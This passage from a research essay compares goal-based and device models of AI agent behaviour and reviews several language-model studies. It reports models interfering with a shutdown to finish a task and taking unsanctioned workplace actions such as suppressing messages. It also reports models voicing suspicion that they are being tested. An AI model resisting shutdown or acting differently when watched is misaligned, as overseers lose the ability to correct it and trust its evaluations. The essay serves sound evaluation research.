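where $\hat\theta_D$ is the best-fitting parameter setting for data $D$, and the sum runs over every data set that could have occurred. The second term is larger when the model can fit more of those data sets well. It doesn't use a prior on the parameters, so an analyst can't reduce it by tuning one.

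Cueva's simulations compared expected utility with a model in which people distort probabilities. Both models had two parameters, but the description-length penalty was 1.88 nats for expected utility and 5.12 for the more flexible probability-distortion model. When expected utility had generated the data, AIC and BIC each identified it 48 percent of the time, cross-validation 68 percent and description length 99 percent. All four methods identified the probability-distortion model about 99 percent of the time or more when it had generated the data.

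In the maze, again with θ no lower than ½, the penalty is 1.3 nats for a named exit, about 4.9 for 64 exits and 13.9 for the restating rewards. The named exit and the list of 64 each fit the observed turns 2.6 nats better than the noise model does. By description length, the named exit therefore beats the noise model by 1.3 nats, and the noise model beats the list by 2.3. For the restating rewards, the penalty exactly cancels the gain from their perfect fit, as the marginal likelihood did. But over ten trips by the system with fixed habits, the gain in fit would outweigh this penalty too. Few observers could calculate the sum exactly for a neural network, because it requires finding the best fit to every possible data set.

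Einsiedler (2026), in *Comparing the Empirical Content of Economic Theories*, counts the prior on the parameters as part of the theory. She argues that held-out scoring estimates accuracy fairly, but that the rule being scored was still chosen using data from the same experiment. She proposes drawing rules at random from the theory's prior and averaging their errors on the new data, without any fitting.

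This resembles the marginal likelihood but penalizes a vague prior more heavily. The marginal likelihood averages probabilities, so a few settings that fit well can make up for many that don't, whereas Einsiedler averages the errors. If we apply her approach to the maze with the log score and a uniform prior on θ, the average score is −1 nat per turn, whatever the system does. Over 20 turns, that is 6.1 nats worse than the noise model, even for a system that never misses the named exit. Because the prior allows every error rate, the model is not useful by this measure, however accurate it would become after fitting.

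Using priors from earlier research on choices between lotteries, Einsiedler found that expected utility kept 85 percent of the completeness it had after fitting, prospect theory kept 66 percent, and disappointment aversion kept only 3 percent. Nearly all of disappointment aversion's apparent success therefore came from fitting. Researchers could test goals in the same way by estimating a reward function and error rate from one group of thirsty mice, then using both unchanged to predict the behavior of mice from another laboratory. Comparing the score of those predictions with the score after refitting would show how much the claim that thirsty mice want water had predicted in advance.

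## Applying the comparison to language-model agents

Researchers have tried most parts of this procedure on language models. Between them, the five main studies below changed the environment, varied the incentives, fitted utilities to choices, and estimated how well a model would do if it made full use of its abilities. But none of them fitted both a goal-based model and a device model to the same behavior and then scored both in environments not used for fitting.

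A *language-model agent* is a language model that a program runs in a loop. The model reads a description of its situation, writes an action, and then reads the result. Unlike with a mouse, an observer can run the agent repeatedly from the same starting point. But the text usually includes the agent's goal, so an observer may be able to predict its behavior just by reading the instructions.

### A grid world with changed layouts

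*A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (Arghal, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI, on grids written as text. The model could see the whole grid and moved one square at a time toward a marked goal. It did ten runs on each of 300 grids, which had sides of 7 to 15 squares and ranged from open floors to mazes without loops.

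The researchers used a search algorithm to find the best available steps and compared each of the model's steps with them. The model took a best step 97.3 percent of the time on the smallest grids and 78.7 percent on the largest. It always took a best step on open floors, but did so 66.6 percent of the time in the mazes without loops.

Only one step is best from any square in those mazes, so we can convert the 66.6 percent into a rough log score. A goal-based model that gives the best step a probability of 0.666 and divides the rest equally among the other three steps would score −1.00 nats per step, compared with −1.39 for random choice. The lead of 0.38 nats per step is large and close to what maximum entropy goal-directedness measures. But random choice is a weak baseline. A rule such as "step toward the goal symbol unless a wall is in the way" would also beat it, and that rule does worst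 in mazes, as the language model did. Arghal and colleagues did not fit such a rule.

They changed the environment by mirroring, rotating and transposing the grids, and by swapping the start with the goal. None of these changes made a statistically significant difference to any of their measures. This is evidence against a fixed habit such as moving right and down, though a small effect could also go undetected. The rule about the goal symbol would still work after all four changes.

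A more revealing test added a key to the grid. When a locked door blocked the way, the language model always fetched the key and reached the goal. When there was no door, the key was useless, but the language model still picked it up in 17 percent of runs, and 75 percent of its wrong steps were toward the key. A goal-based model that rewards only reaching the goal square would not have predicted this behavior. Arghal and colleagues suggest that the language model may have learned from its training text that keys usually help in games.

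They also asked whether mistaken beliefs could explain the model's wrong steps. They trained probes, which are small classifiers that read information from a model's internal activations, to reconstruct the map the model seemed to represent. On average, 57.9 percent of the steps that were wrong on the true map were right on the reconstructed one. Using probes to identify a false belief is better than inventing one after a forecast fails, because the probes provide separate evidence for it.

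But the figure needs a baseline. On an open floor, two of the four possible steps usually lead toward any given square, so nearly half of all steps would fit a map with the goal in a random place. The reconstructed maps also predicted the model's steps less well overall than the true map did (about 82 percent, compared with 87 percent). Predictions improved when the researchers allowed several possible positions for the agent and the goal, but considering more goals makes it easier to find one that fits.

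### Twelve factors in 11 environments

In *Propensity Inference*, Järviniemi, Makins and colleagues (2026) studied what leads models to do things people would disapprove of, such as suppressing a message or dismissing a security alert. They built 11 environments, most set in a workplace, and varied 12 factors independently.

They call six factors strategic because these factors should matter to a system pursuing a goal. The six are whether the prompt gives the system a goal, whether its goal conflicts with people's goals, whether it faces a threat such as replacement, whether people will review its actions, whether the action would work, and whether its reasoning is private. The non-strategic factors include the date, the amount of irrelevant text, and instructions to act independently or to avoid misbehaving.

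They collected 628,653 samples from 23 models and fitted a logistic regression:

$$P(\text{unsanctioned action})=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(b+c_1(F_1)+\dots+c_{12}(F_{12}))}} .$$

Here $b$ sets the baseline rate for a given language model and environment, and $c_i$ gives the effect of each value of factor $F_i$. The prior on $b$ was centered on −3, which corresponds to a rate of about 5 percent, and the priors on the effects were centered on zero.

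To compare the two groups of factors, the regression was fitted with only the strategic factors, with only the non-strategic factors, with all 12, and with none. Let $A'$, $B'$ and $C'$ be the improvements in log-likelihood of the first three fits over the last. The strategic share is $(A'-B'+C')/(2C')$. For example, if the strategic factors alone improved the log-likelihood by 60 nats, the non-strategic factors alone by 50, and all 12 together by 100, the strategic share would be 55 percent. The actual share was slightly over half, and for most models it was between 30 and 70 percent. Six of the 23 models were excluded because they provided too little evidence.

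The regression is a device model rather than a goal-based one, even when all its inputs are strategic, because it turns features of the environment directly into a probability of acting, with no reward function or planning. It would fit data in which a threat makes a system more obedient as easily as data in which a threat makes it less obedient.

The directions of the effects come closer to testing whether a goal explains the behavior, because the researchers had predicted them from arguments about what a strategic system would do. Goal instructions and goal conflicts raised the rate of unsanctioned behavior in 92 percent of the cases where they had a clear effect. The effects of threats and private reasoning were less consistent, and those of review and efficacy were even less consistent.

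Whether the unsanctioned action would work made little difference to whether models took it. This result is directly relevant to Kenton and colleagues' definition of an agent as a system that would act differently if its actions had different effects. Järviniemi and colleagues take the result as some evidence that the consequences of an action did not mainly drive the models. They caution that the models may not have noticed the cues about whether the action would work, which were often subtle, whereas several paragraphs might describe a goal conflict. An observer could check this by asking a separate copy of the model what the action would achieve.

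The study scored the regressions for the two groups of factors on the same samples used to fit them, not on held-out data. The non-strategic factors had 34 possible values in total and the strategic ones had 19, which gave the non-strategic regression more freedom to fit. Järviniemi and colleagues say they should have corrected for this and expect that doing so would raise the strategic share slightly, which seems plausible given the large number of samples.

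Correcting for parameters would still not show whether the results carry over to a new scenario, and two findings give reason to doubt that they do. Two sets of environments with similar themes and structure gave very different strategic shares. When the researchers left out four environments where the "unsanctioned" action might have been well-meant, the strategic share fell substantially for the more capable half of the models. The data are public, so someone could check this by fitting the regression to some scenarios and testing it on the rest.

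### Whether a model does its best

A model that fails at a task may lack the ability or may not be using it. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, separate these by comparing a model's performance with what its own skills should allow:

$$\text{goal-directedness}=\frac{\text{actual performance}-\text{random performance}}{\text{performance at full capability}-\text{random performance}} .$$

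Suppose the task is to build the tallest possible tower from two blocks. If random choices give an average height of 15 cm, full use of the model's skills would give 18 cm, and the model's towers average 17 cm, the model scores 0.67. A model with poor skills can score 1 if it makes full use of them.

To estimate the model's full capability, the researchers tested each skill separately. In one task, the model had to find the height of a single block with a noisy measuring tool, which it could use any number of times. The tool's typical error was 10 percent of the block's height, so averaging four measurements would halve the error. The researchers recorded the errors in the model's final answers, then simulated 10,000 towers. The simulated builder made errors of the same size and always chose the two blocks that seemed tallest.

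The tests covered eight models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic in March and April 2025, with 30 runs for each combination of task and number of blocks. Most models fell short of full goal-directedness, especially when they had to gather information. Every model took fewer measurements per block when measuring was part of a larger task than when it was the whole task. Telling a model to "really go for it" helped but did not close the gap.

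The researchers measured each model's skills on one set of tasks and used them to predict its performance on new tasks, on the hypothesis that the model does its best. Most models performed worse than predicted.

That does not show that the models lacked a goal, because training may also have taught them to be brief, as Everitt and colleagues acknowledge. The study's only goalless alternative was random choice. A device model such as "measure each block once, then build" might have predicted the towers better than random choice or full effort, and it would have been easy to score on the same runs.

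### Consistent errors and scattered errors

Hägele and colleagues' split between bias and variance does not by itself show whether an agent has a goal. Consistent failures need not come from a wrong goal, and an agent's failures can be scattered even when they serve a goal.

On coding tasks, Hägele and colleagues recorded which of a program's tests passed on each attempt and compared the results with a perfect score. Suppose there are ten tests, and an agent whose goal is to make the program fail breaks one at random each time. Its average squared error is 0.1 per test. Each test fails a tenth of the time, so the squared bias is 0.01 and the variance is 0.09. The method would classify 90 percent of the error as incoherent, although the agent achieved its goal on every attempt.

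The study measured bias relative to the right answer and did not fit a goal-based model or a goalless rival, but its evidence about variance is still useful. It split a model's attempts at each question into longer and shorter ones. Variance made up a larger share of the error in the longer attempts, even though accuracy was similar. Averaging several answers divided the variance by roughly the number of answers. A goal-based model of a language-model agent should therefore probably let the error rate rise with the length of the run. Otherwise, an agent that drifts off course may look like one that has changed its goal.

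### Utilities fitted to stated choices

Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, inferred what models want by asking them. They wrote 500 short descriptions of outcomes, such as receiving a pet parrot, and asked 23 models to choose between pairs of them. They repeated the questions with the options in both orders, then gave each outcome a utility with mean μ and variance σ². The probability that a model prefers $x$ to $y$ is

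$$\Phi\!\left(\frac{\mu_x-\mu_y}{s}\right),\qquad s^2=\sigma_x^2+\sigma_y^2 .$$

Here $s$ is the combined spread of the two utilities, and Φ, the cumulative normal distribution, turns the scaled difference into a probability. Utilities fitted the choices of larger models better. Those models were also less likely to choose in circles, preferring $x$ to $y$, $y$ to $z$ and $z$ to $x$. Among the largest models, fewer than 1 percent of sampled triples formed a circle.

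If a model chose by tossing a coin for each pair, a quarter of triples would form circles, so the result is strong evidence against a noise model. It is much weaker evidence against a device model, because a rule that always picks the longer description would never choose in a circle, except for ties, and a utility function would fit its choices perfectly. The same is true of any rule that gives each text a score, even if the score is unrelated to what the system would try to bring about.

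Mazeika and colleagues report how accurately the fitted utilities predict test choices. Such a test can cover new pairs of outcomes but not new outcomes, because the model estimates a separate utility for each outcome and cannot predict choices involving an outcome missing from the fitting data. With 500 outcomes there are 124,750 possible pairs, so predicting choices on new pairs is a meaningful check that the choices are orderly. Passing it does not show that the same preferences would appear in another context.

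Lotteries offer a stricter test. If the agent has utilities in the decision-theoretic sense, its utility for an even chance of $x$ or $y$ should be the average of its utilities for $x$ and $y$, so an observer can predict it before asking. Mazeika and colleagues include this property in their analysis. An even harder test would be to give the agent a task in which its actions bring about either $x$ or $y$, and predict those actions from the utilities it gave when asked.

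| Study | Language models | Goalless comparison | New scenarios |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arghal and colleagues | GPT-OSS-20B | None fitted; they used the best policy as the standard | Changed layouts and tasks, but no frozen fit |
| Järviniemi and colleagues | 23 models | Regressions with no factors or only non-strategic ones | None held out when comparing factors |
| Everitt and colleagues | 8 models | Random choice | Larger tasks predicted from smaller ones |
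| Hägele and colleagues | Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family | None | None held out |
| Mazeika and colleagues | 23 models | None fitted | At most, new pairs of the same outcomes |

### A worked case: shutdown resistance

Palisade Research, an AI safety organization, reported that some models working through a simple task interfered with a shutdown that would have stopped them from finishing. One explanation is that the models had a goal of staying on. Another is that their goal was to finish the task, and the instructions did not make clear that allowing the shutdown came first.

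Self-preservation and ambiguous instructions explain the model's original resistance to shutdown about equally well, but they predict different behavior once the instructions are clear. Google DeepMind's *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?*, a 2025 analysis by Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda, tested this by clarifying the instructions given to Gemini 2.5 Pro. Gemini's written reasoning had suggested that it was resisting to complete what it took to be its main goal. When the prompt explicitly gave priority to complying with shutdown, the resistance vanished.

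To see how such a result would score, suppose a model had resisted in 30 of 100 runs under the original instructions. An observer who thinks it wants to survive whatever the instructions say might keep the forecast at 30 percent. An observer who blames the ambiguity might forecast 2 percent. If the model then complies in all 100 new runs, the first forecast scores −35.7 nats and the second −2.0. (These numbers are invented for illustration.)

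But someone could also hold that the model has a weak wish to survive, which gives way to a clear order. That explanation would forecast compliance too, so the test cannot separate it from the wish to finish the task. Other changes could:

| Change to the situation | Strong wish to survive | Weak wish to survive | Wish to finish the task |
|---|---|---|---|
| The prompt clearly puts shutdown first | Resists | Complies | Complies |
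| Shutdown comes after the task is finished, and the prompt does not mention it | Resists | Sometimes resists | Complies |
| Something other than shutdown threatens the task, and the prompt sets no priority | Leaves it alone | Leaves it alone | Interferes |

The result also may not hold for other models. In the earlier report, *Shutdown resistance in reasoning models*, clearer instructions reduced the behavior in OpenAI's reasoning models but did not eliminate it. A later paper, *Incomplete Tasks Induce Shutdown Resistance in Some Frontier LLMs*, covers 13 models and more than 100,000 trials. It reports that resistance differed greatly between models and depended on how clear and strong the instruction was.

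Models were less likely to obey the instruction when it was in the system prompt than when it was in the user's message, even though developers usually put standing instructions in the system prompt. Neither a wish to survive nor a wish to finish the task predicts this without an extra assumption about how models treat the two kinds of message. Anyone who explains resistance by ambiguity should say in advance how clear an instruction has to be, because otherwise they can call any disobeyed instruction ambiguous.

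Even where the ambiguity explanation succeeds, it replaces one goal with another, that of finishing the task. To test whether the system has any such goal, an observer would need to compare a model with that goal to a device model, such as one that follows whichever instruction is most emphatic.

### Practical obstacles

Naming the goal in the prompt makes a goal-based model look good even if the system is only following instructions. If the prompt says "reach the exit", a model that assumes the system does what the prompt says will make many of the same forecasts. The observer should include that model as a rival, vary the stated goal independently of everything else, and run some trials without a stated goal, as Järviniemi and colleagues did in 11 percent of their samples. Another approach is to add something that the prompt gives no reason to pursue, such as the useless key. Everitt and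 colleagues' score covers only the goal in the prompt, so it cannot detect a goal the system already had.

Language-model scenarios are also easy to copy with small changes, and copies can end up in both the fitting and the test data. Järviniemi and colleagues' 11 environments come from six underlying scenarios. Three of the environments ask an assistant to prioritize workplace messages, and differ mainly in whether the message at stake recommends discontinuing the AI, canceling its improvements or canceling its rollout. An observer who fits a model to two of these and tests it on the third is testing it on nearly the same environment. It is better to hold out all versions of a scenario together.

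The same study shows why repeated samples can be misleading. Repeating a prompt is the right way to measure how much one model's behavior varies in one situation, but it says little about other situations. If $N$ samples come from scenarios with $m$ samples each, and ρ is the correlation between samples from the same scenario, they are worth about

$$\frac{N}{1+(m-1)\rho}$$

independent ones for estimating an average across scenarios. With six scenarios, 1,000 samples from each and a correlation of 0.1, the 6,000 samples are worth about 59. An observer with a fixed budget should usually spend it on more scenarios.

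If a model behaves differently when it suspects a test, a goal that predicts its behavior well in tests may predict it badly in ordinary use. Järviniemi and colleagues scanned 6,794 transcripts from Claude Opus 4.5 and found that the model said it was being tested, or might be, in 30 percent of them. The rate ranged from 2 percent in one environment to 69 percent in another.

Suspicion can also distort a comparison between two versions of a scenario. In the Claude 4.5 models, changing whether an action would work affected suspicion about as much as adding a goal conflict did, so a change in behavior might come from the suspicion. The observer should report how often the model expresses suspicion under each version, and score the runs with and without it separately. This won't catch suspicions that the model doesn't write down, so the observer should also make the scenarios resemble real use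 as closely as possible.

Unsanctioned behavior is rare, so researchers often revise a scenario until some appears. Järviniemi and colleagues describe how this can mislead. Suppose a researcher adjusts a scenario that includes a threat until the model misbehaves, then removes the threat and sees less misbehavior. The threat may have had no effect, because the researcher selected details that happened to produce misbehavior in the version with the threat, and almost any change to that version would reduce it. Järviniemi and colleagues reduced the problem by testing each revision on random combinations of the factors and on randomly chosen models. Testing on new scenarios written after the revisions have stopped would be a further safeguard.

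Finally, a goal-based model needs a planner, and nobody can compute the best policy for an assistant managing a full inbox. Interactions with other agents make planning harder. *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* notes that when two agents' decisions depend on each other, the computation needed to work out what each should do can grow exponentially with the number of possible decisions.

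An observer can get around this in at least three ways. They can use small worlds where search is possible, as Arghal and colleagues did, or measure the agent's skills separately and simulate a system that uses them fully, as Everitt and colleagues did. Where neither is possible, they can forecast only the direction of a change, for example that an agent will take an action less often when the action cannot work. Järviniemi and colleagues suggest that language models could also work out what a hypothesis about decision-making implies in each environment. The observer should then check that the forecasting model can recover a known goal. A forecasting model that resembles the system under test may predict well by imitating that system instead of reasoning from the goal.

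### How finely to describe the goal

A goal is a set of conditions, and one can always add another condition. If a mouse seeks cheese, its goal may be this piece of cheese, any cheese, cheese it can eat now, or an end to its hunger. *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* argues that without precise definitions it is very hard to tell whether a system is directed toward one set of conditions or toward the same set with one more. Better experiments may not solve this problem, and definitions precise enough to solve it may be impractical and may not generalize beyond toy examples.

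Held-out prediction solves part of this problem, because the log score can compare two descriptions whenever they imply different behavior in an environment that the observer can build. For example, "reach the goal square" and "reach the goal square, and pick up keys on the way" give the same forecasts in a grid without keys but different forecasts in a grid with a useless key. GPT-OSS-20B's behavior in the grid with the useless key favors a description that includes some attraction to keys.

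The comparison cannot pick out a single correct description of the agent's goal, though. The observer can build only finitely many environments, and some finer descriptions will always predict the same behavior in all of them. If the agent has only ever met yellow keys, the observer can't tell from its behavior whether it is drawn to all keys or only to yellow ones. If two descriptions predict the same behavior in every possible environment, behavior cannot distinguish them at all.

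This seems less damaging for prediction than the paper's conclusion suggests. An observer can report the coarsest description that predicts as well as its refinements in the environments tested, and list the refinements that the tests could not rule out. How coarse the description should be still depends partly on what the observer needs to know. Someone deciding whether an agent will leave a door locked may not care what color of key it prefers. But the observer's needs don't affect whether a chosen description predicts better than its rivals in a given environment.

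### A template for reporting the comparison

1. **System.** Give the model version, the full prompt, the tools, the sampling settings and the dates of the runs.
2. **Goals.** Write out each reward function and its prior weight, and say which goals the prompt states.
3. **Rivals.** Describe the noise model and at least one device model, including one that follows the prompt.
4. **Planner.** Explain how each goal produces forecasts, what error rate it allows, and what shows that the system is able to reach the goal.
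5. **Split.** List the underlying scenarios used for fitting and those held out, and say what they have in common.
6. **Search.** Record every goal, prompt and scenario tried, including those dropped.
7. **Scores.** Report the log marginal likelihood on the fitting data under at least two reasonable priors. For each held-out scenario, report the difference in log score, then the total with a standard error calculated across scenarios.
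8. **Test recognition.** Say how often the system voiced suspicion, and whether the result changes without those runs.
9. **Claim.** State the result in this form: "In these held-out scenarios, goal X predicted the system's actions better than device model Y by Z nats, with a standard error of E. The tests could not distinguish X from goals V and W."
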